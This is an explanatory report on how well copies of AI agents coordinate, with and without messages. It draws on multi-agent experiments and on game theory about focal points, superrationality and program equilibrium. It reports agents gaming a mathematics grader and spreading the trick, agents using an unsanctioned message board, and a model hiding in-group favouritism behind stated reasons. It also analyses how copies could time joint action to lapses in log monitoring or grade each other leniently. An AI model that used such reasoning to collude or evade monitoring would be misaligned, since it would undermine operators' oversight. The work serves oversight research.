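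Anthropic ran a smaller test of the same ability, known as a *hidden profile* task. Four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to all four favour the wrong option, but some agents also have private facts that should be enough to show the other option is better. The agents talk and then vote.

Across 400 episodes per model, groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Each private fact would fit in a sentence or two, so bandwidth can't explain the difference. Anthropic compares the failures with research showing that people in groups often don't mention what only they know, or stop pressing the point once the others seem to agree.

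An agent that relies on private information also has to notice when it is false. In another Anthropic test, one agent made decisions based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied some of the time. The agent could catch the liar by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports, but its instructions did not suggest that a scout might be unreliable. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

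### When does a team beat one agent?

A team of agents can share information well and still do worse than one agent working alone. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, talked directly to each other, or did both. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025.

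The table shows how the average success rate changed relative to a single agent. In financial analysis, for example, the success rate rose 81%, from 35% to 63%.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
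| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. The Minecraft tasks, however, are sequences of short steps that depend on each other. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did anything useful.

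Teams also tended to be a poor choice when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This was the study's most statistically robust finding. As models improve, a single agent will pass that mark on more tasks, so teams of this kind would be worth using for fewer tasks.

Talking took up a large part of the work. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task. Teams with a coordinator averaged 27.7, and teams whose members also talked directly to each other averaged 44.3 without doing any better. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows roughly as group size to the power 1.7, so doubling the group more than triples the turns. They extrapolate to 157 turns for a group of ten.

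The hard ceiling they infer from this, three or four agents, depends on a fixed token budget. Each team had to share about as many tokens as a single agent received, an average of 4,800 per attempt. Spread over 157 turns, that is about 30 tokens a turn, barely enough for a sentence. A group with a larger budget could talk much more. In tests with up to nine agents, the best team size also varied by model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when its agents talked directly to each other.

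### Searching for flaws and building a game

Anthropic's 45-agent search for security flaws had a much larger budget and a task that divides well. The agents searched 15 open-source projects, reviewed each other's findings on the shared forum, and submitted them to a separate agent that decided whether each flaw was real and new. Running the Mythos Preview model, they found 266 flaws, compared with 21 found by independent agents running the same model.

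Most of that difference comes from how many tokens the agents used and where they could search, rather than from communication. The group used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million, so the group's advantage falls from about thirteen to one in total flaws found to about three to one per token. Anthropic had also told the independent agents to search only the core code of each project, while the group could search anywhere and found roughly half its flaws outside the core code. Within the core code, Anthropic judges that the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

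The group did find different flaws from the independent agents, with only 12 in common. But the group's agents built their own tools and chose where to look, whereas Anthropic had assigned each independent agent a location, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of talking from the benefit of that freedom. A fairer comparison would let independent agents search anywhere, using the same number of tokens as the group.

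A single large program is harder to divide up. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The agents had a forum and a shared code repository, and submitted their work as *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that someone must merge into the main version.

Older models coordinated badly, and worse in larger groups. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, but most were never merged into the game. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, merged most of its pull requests while its agents worked on each other's files.

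Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one of them chief executive, made little difference. All the games were poor, with confusing controls and action that ran at a speed people couldn't follow. The newer models worked together better but didn't produce a better game, perhaps because they couldn't judge whether a game was good.

### A shortcut spreads through a hundred agents

Agents in a group can also quickly spread something their operators don't want. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind had 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents work on 71 mathematics problems. The agents had a public board, private messages, and a library of every accepted solution. Their instructions prohibited cheating.

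In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems correctly. One of them then found a way to trick the automatic grader. Its fake solutions appeared in the library, where others could copy the method, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

Only 14 agents used the trick, five of them after hesitating. Another 24 refused and protested, and 62 never noticed anything wrong, even though the evidence was in a library they could all read. The cheats didn't need the rest of the group to agree or even know. Each accepted solution removed a problem from the list, so the honest agents ran out of work.

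Nearly a quarter of the agents objected, far more than the 1 percent in the earlier calculation about secrecy. Some warned other agents, posted on the board or filed bug reports, and one said it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored integrity. The cheating continued because nobody was monitoring the feedback channel and the agents could not remove false solutions from the library.

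### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a far larger group of agents with a far better result. Solving any one of the official problem's four versions would settle it. Two would show that the fluid's motion always stays smooth, and two that it can break down. OpenAI's staff made the first division of labour themselves, giving these two possibilities to separate groups of agents. Agents could communicate within their own group but not with other groups.

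Nearly 100 agents first worked for about 50 hours on a smaller problem, the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They proved that these equations can break down. OpenAI then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point. It also switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through.

The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents running at once. They finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to produce and check a version of the proof that a computer could verify.

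The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages, which is only about 270 each, or three an hour. If every message had gone to every agent, each would have received over 30,000 an hour. At 100 tokens a message, that would have filled a 128,000-token context in two and a half minutes. Most messages must therefore have gone to a few recipients, or most agents must have left them unread.

In its account, OpenAI doesn't explain how agents in the large group divided the work. It also doesn't compare them with 10,000 agents working separately, so it's unclear how much the messages contributed. Staff used Codex to arrange the best-documented exchange of ideas between groups. The result shows that a very large group can make progress on one hard problem, but some of the coordination came from people and a central summary.

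### What better models can fix

Most of the failures in these experiments come from a lack of skill. Anthropic's hidden-profile groups all had the same opportunity to talk, and changing the model raised their accuracy from worse than chance to about 85%. The pull requests also improved with newer models, although the forum and repository stayed the same. In the number games, the small models had all the information they needed to agree.

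Progress is uneven, though. Some newer models avoided conflicts by avoiding shared work, and Anthropic concludes that greater intelligence doesn't automatically produce coordination. Copies can also fail to use a communication channel because they think alike. When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. The agents could have warned each other about problems, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

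Better models may need fewer messages and be better at choosing which ones to open, but reading will remain a bottleneck when many agents depend on each other's latest results. Collusion can require less reading, as in DeepMind's experiment, where the cheating needed only one library and a few readers.

Operators therefore can't rely on poor teamwork to prevent collusion. The 41.6% success rate applies to small models trying to agree through conversation, and agents that can run consensus software don't need to agree that way. Large groups can also communicate through improvised channels. The roughly 1,200 agents that METR (2026) investigated used an unsanctioned message board.

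## What can copies coordinate on without exchanging messages?

Even if an operator closed every communication channel between the copies, they would still share the same weights, often the same prompt, and any public facts they can all look up. Game theorists and philosophers have studied four ways for players to use this kind of common ground to coordinate. Players can choose an option that stands out, reason that someone just like them will reach the same conclusion, read each other's code, or act on a random number they can all see.

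### Options that stand out

Suppose a couple lose each other in a department store and have never agreed where to meet. The husband can't just predict where his wife will go, because she will go where she expects him to go. Schelling (1980) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that they still have a good chance of finding each other. Each looks for a focal point, a place so obvious that the other is bound to find it obvious too.

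Schelling tried similar puzzles on an informal sample of people, who won if their answers matched.

| Puzzle | Most common answer | People who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Say heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Tick one of sixteen squares in a grid | Upper left corner | 24 of 41 |
| Choose a time to meet in New York | Noon | Nearly all |
| Write any positive number | 1 | Two-fifths |
| Name any amount of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |

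Two people from this sample would both tick the upper left square about a third of the time, while two people ticking squares at random would match one time in sixteen. Larger groups match less often. If each person has a 36 in 42 chance of saying heads, ten people would all say heads only 21% of the time, which is still about a hundred times as often as ten tossed coins would all land the same way.

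A focal point has to be unique as well as prominent. A couple separated in a store can't count on meeting at the lost-and-found office if there are several. If a map shows three similar houses, two parachutists who each head for a house have a one-in-three chance of meeting. When Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who chose the house all met, and the four who chose a crossroads all went to different ones.

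Which option stands out also depends on who is choosing. Only someone who knows mathematics would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregularly shaped area. Copies of one model have an advantage because whatever stands out to one of them probably stands out to the rest. If ten copies must choose the same address from a list of four random strings, they can all choose the first. If an operator shuffles the list separately for each copy, they could instead choose the address that comes first alphabetically.

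### Habits and conventions

Training could give copies a common rule in several ways. A model that learns from human writing picks up human focal points, such as noon and the number 1. Developers may also train copies in groups and reward them for joint success. A rule that works, such as "the copy with the lowest number goes first", can end up in the weights, and every later copy has it from the start, even if nobody wrote it down.

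Copies may follow the same rule for different reasons. Eighteen of Anthropic's 30 game-building agents may have named their branch "mvp-game-loop" because the model tends to produce that name, and each might have picked it even when working alone. By contrast, each member of the couple in the department store goes to the lost-and-found office only because they expect the other to go there.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) separates conventions from mere regularities. Everyone eats and sleeps, but those aren't conventions, whereas driving on the right is. The best-known definition comes from a 1969 book, also called *Convention*, by the philosopher David Lewis. A regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if the following things are true and are common knowledge in the group:

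- Everyone conforms to it.
- Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
- Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
- As long as all but one conform, everyone prefers that the last one does too.
- Everyone would feel the same way about some alternative regularity if the others followed that instead.

By this definition, copies that don't know about each other can't have a convention, no matter how similarly they act. Some philosophers think the definition is too strict. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore criticize the common-knowledge condition, and Tyler Burge argues that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists.

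Telling copies that the others won't go along can break up a convention, because each copy conforms only while it expects the rest to. It won't affect a habit, which the operator would have to change through the prompt or further training. To tell a convention from a habit, operators could give the same task to copies that believe they are alone and see whether the behaviour persists.

Habits are also less adaptable than deliberate attempts to match. If the copies learn that half the group runs on another company's model, those acting from habit carry on as before, while those trying to match can switch to an option that both models would find obvious.

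### Reasoning that a copy will choose alike

A focal point helps players who want to match each other's choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so they need another reason to cooperate. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, proposed one and tested it on twenty friends. Each friend chose once, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice counted in a separate game with each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If only one of a pair defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

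Hofstadter argued that all twenty players should cooperate. A schoolgirl who divides 507 by 13 and gets 39 can be sure that a careful schoolboy in another state will get 39 too, although neither affects the other. If reasoning alone settles the dilemma, it must give every player the same answer, so they will either all cooperate or all defect, and everyone is better off if they all cooperate. Hofstadter called players *superrational* if they reason this way and rely on the others to do the same.

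Fourteen of his friends defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. Even some of the six had other reasons for cooperating. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want to appear in an international journal as a defector.

Demski notes in an Alignment Forum entry that Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality. One principle Hofstadter's examples suggest is to reason as if you controlled the other player's policy, at least in games where both players are in the same position.

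Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, rejects this kind of reasoning. He holds *causal decision theory*, the view that an action is rational because of what it causes. One prisoner's choice has no effect on the other's, so each prisoner does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Lewis would defect even if he were certain that both prisoners would decide alike. Leslie (1991) replies that a person who throws a stone makes certain that an exact double throws one too. He calls this "quasi-causing" the double's act, and considers it as good as causation for getting things done.

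The dispute can arise even if the two players aren't exact doubles. With Hofstadter's payoffs, a player who treats their own choice as evidence about the other's expects to do better by cooperating if there is more than a 5 in 7 chance, or about 71%, that the two will choose alike. In Lewis's version, where defecting gains a prisoner $1,000 and the partner's cooperation is worth $1 million, the chance only has to exceed 50.05%. Copies of one model may well be likely enough to choose alike to exceed both thresholds.

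The side a model takes would depend on its training. The dispute matters only when a copy can gain by betraying the others, for instance if the operator rewards any copy that reports a scheme. If ten copies only want to meet, none of them gains by betraying the others, and under both theories a copy should go where it expects the others to be.

Players who would all gain by cooperating can still decide against it because they doubt one another. In a game devised by Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, each of twenty people can press a button to get $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. A player may suspect that one of the others will waver, realise that the others must be thinking the same, and press to be safe. If the others decide independently, holding back has the higher expected payoff as long as each of them has less than an 11%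 chance of pressing. With 1,200 players, that chance would have to be below 0.2%.

### Reading each other's code

Players can remove much of this doubt if they can inspect each other. In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a computer program, and the programs can read one another before choosing. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

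Two such programs cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, so neither player gains by switching. This works even for players who accept Lewis's view, because each player's choice of program affects what the other program does.

Tennenholtz extends the method to any game with any number of players. The shared program specifies what each player does and how to punish anyone whose program differs. It can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could secure if all the others worked against them. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the idea in 1988 and Tennenholtz with formalising it.

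The arrangement is fragile because it requires an exact match, and one extra space makes two programs different. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses provability logic to avoid this. Its programs can look for a proof that the other program will cooperate, so they don't need to be identical.

Copies of a language model with different contexts aren't identical programs in Tennenholtz's sense, even though they share their weights. A copy usually can't inspect another copy's weights or context, and may have only the operator's word that the others are copies. Agents with access to the same computer could write short programs of this kind and leave them there to act on their behalf. But if copies can read each other's programs there, they could also leave each other messages, so the shared computer is a communication channel.

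### Random numbers that everyone can see

A public random number lets players choose a joint plan that nobody fixed in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together but prefer different restaurants, Luigi's and Fabio's. Each scores 2 for meeting at their favourite restaurant, 1 for meeting at the other, and 0 for missing each other. In the equilibrium where they randomise separately, each averages two-thirds of a point, because they often go to different restaurants. If they both watch the same coin and go to Luigi's on heads and Fabio's on tails, each averages 1.5.

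The coin gives them a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept the economist Robert Aumann introduced in a 1974 paper. Each player follows its signal because it can't do better by acting differently, as long as the others follow theirs. Traffic lights work the same way for drivers at a junction.

A signal sometimes works better if each player sees only part of it. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses the game of chicken, where two players each choose to yield or push on. If both yield, they score 6 each. If only one yields, that player scores 2 and the other 7. If neither yields, both score 0. The players average about 4.7 each if they randomise separately and 4.5 each if a public coin decides who yields.

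Now suppose a device chooses at random among three plans (the first player pushes on, the second does, or neither does) and tells each player only their own part. A player told to push on knows that the other will yield. A player told to yield can't tell what the other will do, but scores 4 on average by yielding and only 3.5 by pushing on. Both players therefore follow their instructions, and each averages 5. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reports that a vast majority of subjects in laboratory experiments follow a mediator's recommendations.

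Copies could take their public number from a lottery result, a share price or the date. But the operator could discover their plan by showing the same number to another copy of the model and seeing what it does.

### News that only one copy has

Whichever method they use, copies that exchange no messages can each act only on what all the copies share, what that copy has seen, and its own random draws. Aumann builds this limit into his model by letting a player's action vary only with that player's own information.

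For example, suppose ten copies score only if they all choose the same working address. Address A works 70% of the time and is worth 10 points to the group when it does. Address B always works but is worth only 6. If the copies can't exchange messages, they do best by all choosing A, which averages 7 points. If one copy could check A and tell the others, the group would average 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 points, which is 1.8 more than without messages. If A worked only half the time, copies that couldn't exchange messages would do better to choose B.

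A copy with private information usually has to adapt to the copies that lack it. In Schelling's parachutist problem, two parachutists may land close together and far from the only house on the map, but both still walk to the house because neither knows where the other is. In another version, player A knew where B had landed, B did not know where A was, and both knew this. Most people in B's position stayed where they were, and nearly all of those in A's position walked the whole way to B.

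News that reaches every copy separately is much easier to coordinate on. If all ten copies try the address and get an error, each can follow a rule from training and move to the backup. So if an operator blocks messages but lets every copy read the same news site, the copies can still respond together to public events.

### Ten copies, ten tasks

Copies that reason alike have trouble taking different roles. In one of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people may each send a telegram, and if exactly one does, that person wins a billion dollars. If they all reason alike and leave nothing to chance, either all of them send a telegram or none does, so nobody wins. They do best if each rolls a twenty-sided die and sends a telegram only on one particular number. Even then, someone wins just 38% of the time.

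Chance works even less well for the ten copies with ten tasks. The first copy always picks a free task, the second has a 9 in 10 chance of doing so, and so on, which makes the chance of covering all ten

10/10 × 9/10 × 8/10 × … × 1/10 = 10!/10¹⁰ ≈ 0.00036

If ten copies each independently pick one of ten tasks at random, they cover about 65% of the tasks on average, because the chance that all ten miss a given task is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A shared preference for one task lowers coverage. If each copy has a 50% chance of picking the first task and otherwise chooses evenly among the other nine, they cover only about 49% on average.

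Extra copies can make up for a lack of coordination. If fifty copies each pick one of ten tasks at random, with equal probability, they cover all ten about 95% of the time, which may be good enough if copies are cheap to run.

Copies can pick different tasks without exchanging messages if each has its own number, as when its prompt includes "you are number seven". Four bits are enough to number ten copies, and eleven bits for 1,200. In Tennenholtz's general method, all the players submit identical text, but the program looks up its own player's number and carries out that player's part. A public random number doesn't solve the problem, because copies that see the same number and follow the same rule pick the same task. Private random draws make the copies different, but no copy has access to the others' draws.

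The copies also have to know which numbers are in use. Suppose each copy reads a long identification number from its own machine and uses the last digit to choose its task. If those digits are random, some copies will probably have the same one, and the group will again cover only about 65% of the tasks. If each copy instead has a list of all ten identification numbers, it can sort the list and take the task that matches its own position. A list of the servers they run on would work just as well. Even a perfect division of tasks can't adjust to a failure, though, because if copy seven crashes, the others don't know that task seven still needs doing.

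### Recognising the right moment

Copies with accurate clocks can easily coordinate on a rule such as "act at noon". A rule such as "act once the operators have stopped checking the logs" is much harder to coordinate on, because each copy has to judge from its own context whether the operators have stopped. Some copies may miss the change, and others may think it has happened when it hasn't.

Suppose each copy has a 99% chance of recognising the real occasion and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on any earlier day. If n copies err independently, the probability that they all recognise the occasion is 0.99ⁿ, and the probability that at least one has a false alarm on a given earlier day is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

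| Copies | All recognise the real occasion | At least one false alarm in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1% |
| 100 | 37% | 10% |
| 1,200 | 0.0006% | 70% |

A stricter cue would reduce false alarms, but more copies would miss the real occasion. Missed cues matter little if the plan needs only most of the group, since about 1,188 of the 1,200 copies would still act. False alarms are a bigger problem because a single copy that acts early may alert the operator. Even a group of ten copies has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm over 30 days.

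If the copies tend to make the same mistakes, they are more likely to all recognise the real occasion to act, and less likely to have any one of them act early on a given day. But a false alarm may cause many copies to act at once. An operator could exploit this by staging a false occasion and watching how the copies respond.

Some joint behaviour doesn't require copies to act at the same time. For example, copies can grade leniently whenever they review each other's work, and one copy that grades strictly doesn't stop the others from being lenient.

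## How well do copies of current models coordinate without messages?

Shared training gives copies of a model plenty to coordinate on, but they may not use it well. Researchers have mostly tested this with short games in which each copy chooses once, without seeing the others' choices.

### Games between two copies

Sinishaw and colleagues ran about 53,000 games of this kind with 13 models. They told each copy that its counterparts ran the same model, showed it the payoffs and asked it to maximise its own reward. The two-player games had two to ten options.

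Each pair's score depends on how its joint payoff, a, compares with three others. N is the joint payoff in a Nash equilibrium where both players use the same strategy (the worst such equilibrium, if there are several), O is the best possible joint payoff, and W is the worst possible.

- If a is at least N, the score is (a − N)/(O − N).
- If a is below N, the score is (a − N)/(N − W).

A score of 0 therefore matches the equilibrium, 1 is the best possible result and −1 the worst. In the game where one copy earns 3 and the other 2 if they choose the same option, and both earn nothing otherwise, randomising independently earns them an average of 1.2 each, so N is 2.4, O is 5 and W is 0. A pair that averages 3.7 in total scores 0.5, and a pair that always chooses different options scores −1.

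Two of the thirteen models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, were frontier models, and the rest were small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Gemini scored a perfect 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna did almost as well in four and noticeably worse in the other three.

| Game | To score 1, the copies must | GPT-5.6 Luna | Small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Both take a risky option that pays only if both take it | 0.86 or higher | 0.7–0.9 for two of the best |
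| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | 0.47–0.60 | Mostly 0.2–0.65 |
| Battle of the sexes | Choose the same option, though each has a different favourite | 0.47–0.60 | Some far below 0 |
| Anti-coordination | Choose different options | 0.86 or higher | Several below −0.5 |

The small models did worst when the copies had to act differently from each other. In an anti-coordination game with two options, a score of −0.5 means the copies chose different options only a quarter of the time, half as often as if they had chosen at random. Larger models in this group didn't consistently beat smaller ones.

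The frontier models' success at anti-coordination is harder to explain. In a two-option game, two copies that draw independently from the same probabilities can choose different options at most half the time, which corresponds to a score of 0. A score of 0.86 means they chose differently 93% of the time, so something must have distinguished them. Sinishaw and colleagues queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, but they write that the copies had no player number to break the tie. If the prompts revealed the numbers, a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option" would be enough, and the small models failed to use it. The result would then be evidence that frontier copies can use a difference they are given, but not that they can create one.

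Copies often cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, as Hofstadter's superrational players would, even though each would have earned more by defecting. But every copy knew that it faced the same model, so we can't tell from the scores whether it cooperated for that reason or would have cooperated with anyone.

### From pairs to teams

Coordination mostly broke down when Sinishaw and colleagues tested two teams of two or three copies each instead of pairs. The payoff in these games depends on how many members of each team choose each option. In the team version of the coordination game, both teams gain if they divide between the options in similar proportions. The two best models scored only 0.13 in this game with two options, and one of them, Gemma 4 e4B, fell to −0.12 with three.

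With three options, almost every model scored below 0 in almost every kind of team game. The main exception was a game in which each team needed enough members to choose a particular option. The two best models scored 0.21 and 0.24 in that game. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that copies struggle to predict how their teammates will divide. A team of three can split in 4 ways between two options and in 10 ways among three.

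The researchers didn't test the two frontier models in teams because each trial needed 4 to 10 paid model calls and the full set would have cost too much. The collapse was therefore observed only in models with at most 14 billion parameters. Results from pairs are a poor guide to how the frontier models would have done in teams, since Gemma 4 e4B was one of the best models in teams but scored −0.88 in the two-player battle of the sexes. How well copies of frontier models coordinate in groups of four remains unknown, and the experiments tested nothing close to groups of 1,200.

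### Choosing what stands out

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on questions that have no right answer, such as choosing one of five times during the week. The human answers came from earlier experiments with about 50 people each in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

They measured agreement with the *coordination index*, which is the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. If n players answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is the sum of mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) over all the options, divided by n(n − 1). Suppose ten copies choose among five options, and six choose A, three choose B and one chooses C. The index is

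(6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 0.4

Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalised index of 2.0. Random choice gives about 1, and complete agreement on one of five options gives 5. The table shows the average normalised index when players picked an option they liked and when they tried to match a partner.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
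| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agreed much more when they were trying to match each other. The models agreed about twice as often as chance even when they had no reason to match, and trying to match added fairly little. Most of their agreement therefore seems to come from giving the same answers by default.

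Models from the same family, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, agreed with each other more than models from different families did. When Aharon and colleagues pooled the families, people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions. Each family in the table contains two or three different models, so copies of a single model might agree even more.

Large groups are far from unanimous even at the best score in the table. With five options, a normalised index of 2.50 means that two answers match half the time. This happens if about 70% of copies choose the most popular option and the rest spread out evenly over the other four. Ten such copies would all choose the most popular option only about 3% of the time.

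More reasoning did not clearly improve scores and sometimes lowered them. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option. That works when all copies see the list in the same order, but Aharon and colleagues varied the order. A model that reasons longer can also find too many ways for an option to stand out. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing a partner's choice mostly said 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. When the prompt mentioned Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year the city's football club won the league.

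### Agreement that nobody asked for

Anthropic has seen agents make the same choices during longer and more open-ended tasks. In one case, 18 of 30 agents named their code branch "mvp-game-loop", though they could have used almost any name. The coordination index, which is the chance that two agents chosen at random from the 30 used the same name, was at least 35%.

In another experiment, agents wrote short stories and criticised each other's work. They had no guidance on what to write about, yet several agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked agents for an impressive program, most chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

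Being alike also lowered the agents' rewards. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. An agent earns a high reward by defecting while its partner is still cooperating, but it can't do that if they all defect at the same moment.

In the most extreme case, agents shared a system with limited capacity for running jobs and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job. Each agent could reasonably conclude that asking more often would help, but together they flooded the system.

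These are selected examples, and Anthropic doesn't report how often similar runs produced no such coincidence. But they do show that copies can converge even when they have a huge number of options, as when choosing a story's title.

### Why sameness helps matching and harms sharing

The same tendency to agree raises two copies' chance of meeting and lowers their chance of dividing up work by the same amount. If they choose among five options at random, they match 20% of the time and differ 80%. With a coordination index of 0.4, they match 40% of the time and differ 60%.

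Copies that reason identically can also fail to share a limited resource. Suppose 100 copies each decide whether to use a server that can handle 60 of them. If each copy tosses its own coin, about 50 use the server, and more than 60 do so less than 2% of the time. If all the copies reason their way to the same answer, either all 100 use the server and overload it, or none do and it sits idle. This happens even if each copy uses the server half the time on average.

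Economists call this the El Farol problem, after a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't too full. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reviews earlier work, which found that simple agents with varied strategies can keep attendance close to capacity, while agents that reason alike swing between overcrowding the bar and leaving it too empty.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested a similar game with seven agents that couldn't exchange messages. The agents ran on very small models (124 to 410 million parameters) and used recent demand to predict whether a shared resource would have room. When it had room for fewer than about half the agents, a mixture of different models that also learned from experience overloaded it more often than a simple baseline did. When it had room for more than half, the mixture did better than the baseline.

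The baseline, which Johnson describes as a population of identical agents, is a calculation in which each agent tosses a separate coin weighted to suit the capacity. With room for one agent out of seven, each would try with a probability of one in seven, and the resource would be overloaded about 26% of the time. In the experiment, agents that learned and formed groups overloaded it 91.5% of the time. The baseline does well because its agents choose independently and with the right odds, whereas real copies that reason alike do neither by default. In another of Johnson's calculations, identical agents that learned from results could all make the same choice, and they did worst when the resource was scarce.

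Giving each copy a different number or time slot solves the problem, as it does for dividing up tasks. Copies that want to share a resource against the operator's wishes would need to find such a difference themselves.

### Can a model recognise its own copies?

Copies can make the same choice by habit without recognising each other. Recognition matters more when cooperation is risky, because a copy's decision to cooperate may depend on whether the other agent is likely to reason the same way.

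The evidence that models can recognise their own writing is mixed. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models write 1,000 passages of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words. Each model tried to name the author of each passage from a list of all ten. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, barely better than guessing. Only four or five of them ever named themselves. For the longer passages, almost 98% of all guesses went to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts.

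*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites other researchers' findings that models could sometimes pick out their own text and that further training could make them very good at it. A lab could therefore create this ability on purpose, or perhaps by accident.

Models may also keep track of which text they wrote without being able to report it. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) found that 13 of 25 open models represent their own earlier messages differently from other text. But tracking its own messages within a conversation isn't enough for a copy to tell whether an unfamiliar agent runs on the same model.

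In a working group, style seems to matter much less than labels. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9 to 25 agents from several model families choose a leader or vote members out. The agents could send messages, and the researchers varied only what each agent knew about the others' identities.

When the agents could see model family names, they split into factions along those lines in every experiment, although they gained nothing by it. They did the same when the names were false and when colours replaced the names. Without labels, they formed no factions, even though messages from a model's own family were slightly more predictable to it. In the cooperative tasks, labels lowered the success rate from 96% to 81%.

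### Do models favour their own?

Labels also affect individual decisions. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how readily five models comforted, helped or gave resources to another model. On average, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own families better than other models, while Grok 4.3 treated other Grok models worse.

In one test, Claude could share resources with a coworker that was competing for them. It shared 51% of the time with GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude, but 15% of the time with another Claude labelled as GPT-5.5. The coworker's real identity had no significant effect. When Claude shared with a supposed Claude, it usually said it did so for efficiency, so an operator who read only its explanation would probably miss the favouritism.

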